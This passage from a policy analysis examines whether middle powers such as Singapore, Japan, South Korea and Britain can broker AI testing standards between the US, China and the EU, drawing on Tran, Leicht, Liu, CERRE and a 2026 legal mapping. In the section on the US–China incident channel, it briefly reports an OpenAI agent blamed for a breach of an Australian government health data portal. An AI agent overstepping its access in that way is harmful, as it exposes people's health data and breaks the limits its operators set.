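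- Normative intermediation: the state changes the goals that others negotiate about. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to turn the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

### How well the theory fits the cases

Singapore's conduct fits selective alignment closely. It has mapped AI Verify to American and Chinese documents, it trains officials jointly with ANSI, and it belongs to Pax Silica while it considers WAICO. The results fit less well. No American, European or Chinese regulator has promised to accept AI Verify records as proof of anything, although Tran writes that Singapore makes its frameworks "indispensable in a fragmented regulatory environment". AI Verify also sets no pass mark, so a foreign authority has little to rely on.

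South Korea's chip diplomacy matches Tran's description of hedging, but its standards work does not, because a Korean researcher has spent years moving testing projects forward in SC 42. Hedging can benefit a country without helping it act as a broker, because it does not resolve the disputed clause.

Japan comes nearest to normative intermediation, but there is no evidence that it carried the G7's language into the UN resolution that China co-sponsored.

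Britain seems to have gained influence from its place inside one camp's standards bodies, where its officials could submit a text and argue for it. This differs from Tran's theory, in which a state gains influence from its position between the powers.

Opacity also limits the certifier. A tester in Singapore or London cannot see inside an American model either, and usually needs the developer's permission to test a closed one. The Network's exercises showed how much a score can depend on the settings, the language and the judge model. Camps that doubt the tests have no reason to defer to whoever runs them.

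These mismatches do not refute Tran, who explicitly does not offer a full causal theory. Tran does not claim that a central position automatically brings leverage, or that governments chose these strategies consciously. Tran also acknowledges leaving out Canada and giving the EU too little attention. The theory is most useful as a description of what a broker could offer, and Tran leaves it to later research to turn it into testable predictions.

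### Leicht's case against seeking leverage

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates in middle powers should leave frontier development alone. He says a middle power cannot govern a foreign developer directly and can only set conditions for access to its own market. If a condition becomes a real burden, the developer can ask the US government for help, and the middle power risks retaliation. Leicht thinks the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is well made but doubts that the EU could enforce a requirement that seriously hurt an American company.

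He also thinks the best moment has passed. Rules with effects abroad work best when mid-level officials settle them quietly and companies build their procedures around them before political opposition forms. His example is the EU's data-protection law. AI now has the attention of voters and heads of government, so there is little chance of repeating that success.

Leicht thinks that trying anyway lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports. He also thinks safety advocates lose credibility at home when they ask a government to use its scarce influence for the whole world's benefit. He would rather have them work on defences against AI misuse, on protecting people from economic loss, and on national AI strategies. He does not think the movement can do both, because its talent and money are limited.

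AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), an earlier essay by Leicht, describes the dependence behind this advice. Middle powers need computing power, model weights and access to advanced systems, and they control none of these. If the great powers restrict access to their best technology, other countries may have to choose a patron. Two American measures from 2026 fit this account well: the directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models, and the new chip licences for Singapore.

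### Replies to Leicht

Much of Leicht's criticism concerns compulsion, so it does not apply to a country that proposes a voluntary standard. American companies help write SC 42's documents, and they would save money if one test satisfied customers on three continents. His argument applies again once a government makes a method a condition for selling a model, and a broker should expect resistance at that point.

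Standards committees also offer some of the quiet that Leicht believes is gone. ETSI worked on the British code in the months after the dispute over the Paris declaration, and no politician is known to have interfered. This may not last, since the White House has promised to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies.

Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, does not answer Leicht directly but sees middle powers as stronger, arguing that power is spread throughout the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip production depends on, and Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon for China. Liu proposes that countries with such strengths form small coalitions and bargain together. Leicht accepts that chip suppliers have leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".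 Liu describes a research programme whose ideas have yet to be tested against events. It is also hard to see how a threat to withhold silicon would improve a clause on red teaming.

National interest can be a reason to work on standards. A hospital in Osaka that buys a foreign model needs to know how the model fails in Japanese, which tests in English may not reveal. According to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE, middle powers favour common rules because these protect their citizens from harm by foreign providers and give their own companies some opportunity.

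CERRE recommends that the EU partner with the middle powers as an alternative to the American and Chinese models. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project and could benefit from more uniform rules, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. A partnership with the EU might give Britain or Japan more say in Brussels. It would also align them more closely with the EU, which could make Washington and Beijing less willing to accept them as brokers.

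Leicht's argument is most persuasive about plans to force developers to change. It does not rule out a country offering developers a test they would want to use anyway.

### What middle powers have put into law

A broker's weight also depends on its own law, and the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues allows a comparison. Five researchers searched twenty jurisdictions for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI that had appeared by 30 July 2026. They read the original texts, found 101 relevant instruments and recorded individual provisions in four areas:

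- assessment of systemic risk;
- evaluation and verification;
- prohibitions and the monitoring of serious incidents;
- reporting of serious incidents.

If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded that too. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions are binding, and only the EU's include a duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Japan has economy-wide instruments in all four areas, but none are binding, and Canada has nothing on reporting serious incidents. South Korea has five binding provisions on systemic risk, more than any other jurisdiction in the sample. Only South Korea and the EU use a capability threshold in their definitions to decide which models a law covers.

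These gaps reduce what a broker can offer. If Singapore asked the European Commission to accept test reports based on ISO/IEC 42119-8, the Commission could in principle count them towards a legal duty. Singapore could not reciprocate, because it has no binding evaluation duty that a European report could satisfy. It has to bargain instead with its expertise, its vote and the usefulness of the method.

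South Korea has a little more to offer because its regulator could count a test method towards the AI Basic Act's risk-assessment duty. But a country with few binding rules has less to defend in a negotiation, and rivals may more readily see it as neutral.

The mapping is an incomplete measure of influence. Schwab and colleagues studied legal and policy texts, not what authorities do with them. They excluded voluntary company commitments and did not map non-binding international initiatives, which make up much of the work compared here. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They also warn against generalizing from the twenty jurisdictions they chose.

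### Whether agreement would have come anyway

Even if every entry in the table is correct, the middle powers may not have made a difference. They may have chosen subjects on which the camps were already close, then taken credit for an agreement the camps would have reached anyway.

This objection applies most strongly to the Hiroshima code, because the code built on policies that the G7 members already had. Another G7 chair might have obtained much the same text.

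The objection is weaker for the Network. Institutes working alone would probably not have found out why the same model got different maths scores in the pilot. The United States helped lead the pilot, so it does not prove that such an exercise required a middle power to arrange it. The middle powers' contribution is easier to see in the later rounds, which they kept going as the Americans stepped back.

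ETSI had a group on AI security from 2019 and would probably have produced some standard without the British code, but that standard is unlikely to have contained the same 72 provisions. Britain therefore changed what the Europeans agreed on, though they might have reached an agreement without it.

SC 42's closed files could settle some of these questions. A researcher would look for a written objection from one camp, followed by new wording from a middle power and then the withdrawal of the objection. The researcher could also compare projects whose editors came from middle powers with similar projects whose editors came from the camps. The public resolutions of October 2024 give only a hint. They include a British and American objection to a proposal with an Indian editor, which suggests that an editor from outside the camps does not guarantee an easy start.

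### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China may also decide that they don't need a broker. In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held a first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

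In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the remark in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and HeadTopics gives a matching account in *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails".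 The White House did not answer a request for further comment on the agreement (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). As of 22 November, no one had publicly confirmed that the separate round planned for that month had taken place.

Bessent's remark about testing matters most for a broker. If American and Chinese officials compare their test methods themselves, Singapore has less information to relay between them. A test method both powers already used would also carry more weight in SC 42 than almost anything a middle power could propose.

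The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a more modest result, a way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. One of them, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other side. Defining such terms is ordinary standards work, and SC 42 has a project on incident reporting that could provide a draft.

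A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries. VOA reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal. Nothing announced so far would oblige either power to warn a third country about such an agent. The Europeans are not part of the talks either, so a test method the two powers agreed on would still need a way to enter European standards.

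The two powers also disagree about where wider rules should come from. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. SC 42 may be an acceptable alternative because its standards are voluntary and both countries already vote there.

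Trade disputes could interrupt the dialogue. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China has threatened countermeasures against the November chip controls. If the trade consultations break down, the AI talks may stop too, but SC 42 can continue its work.

Middle powers would still have a role even if the dialogue succeeded. If ANSI and China's Standardization Administration jointly proposed a test method to SC 42, at least three other countries would have to supply experts before the project could begin.
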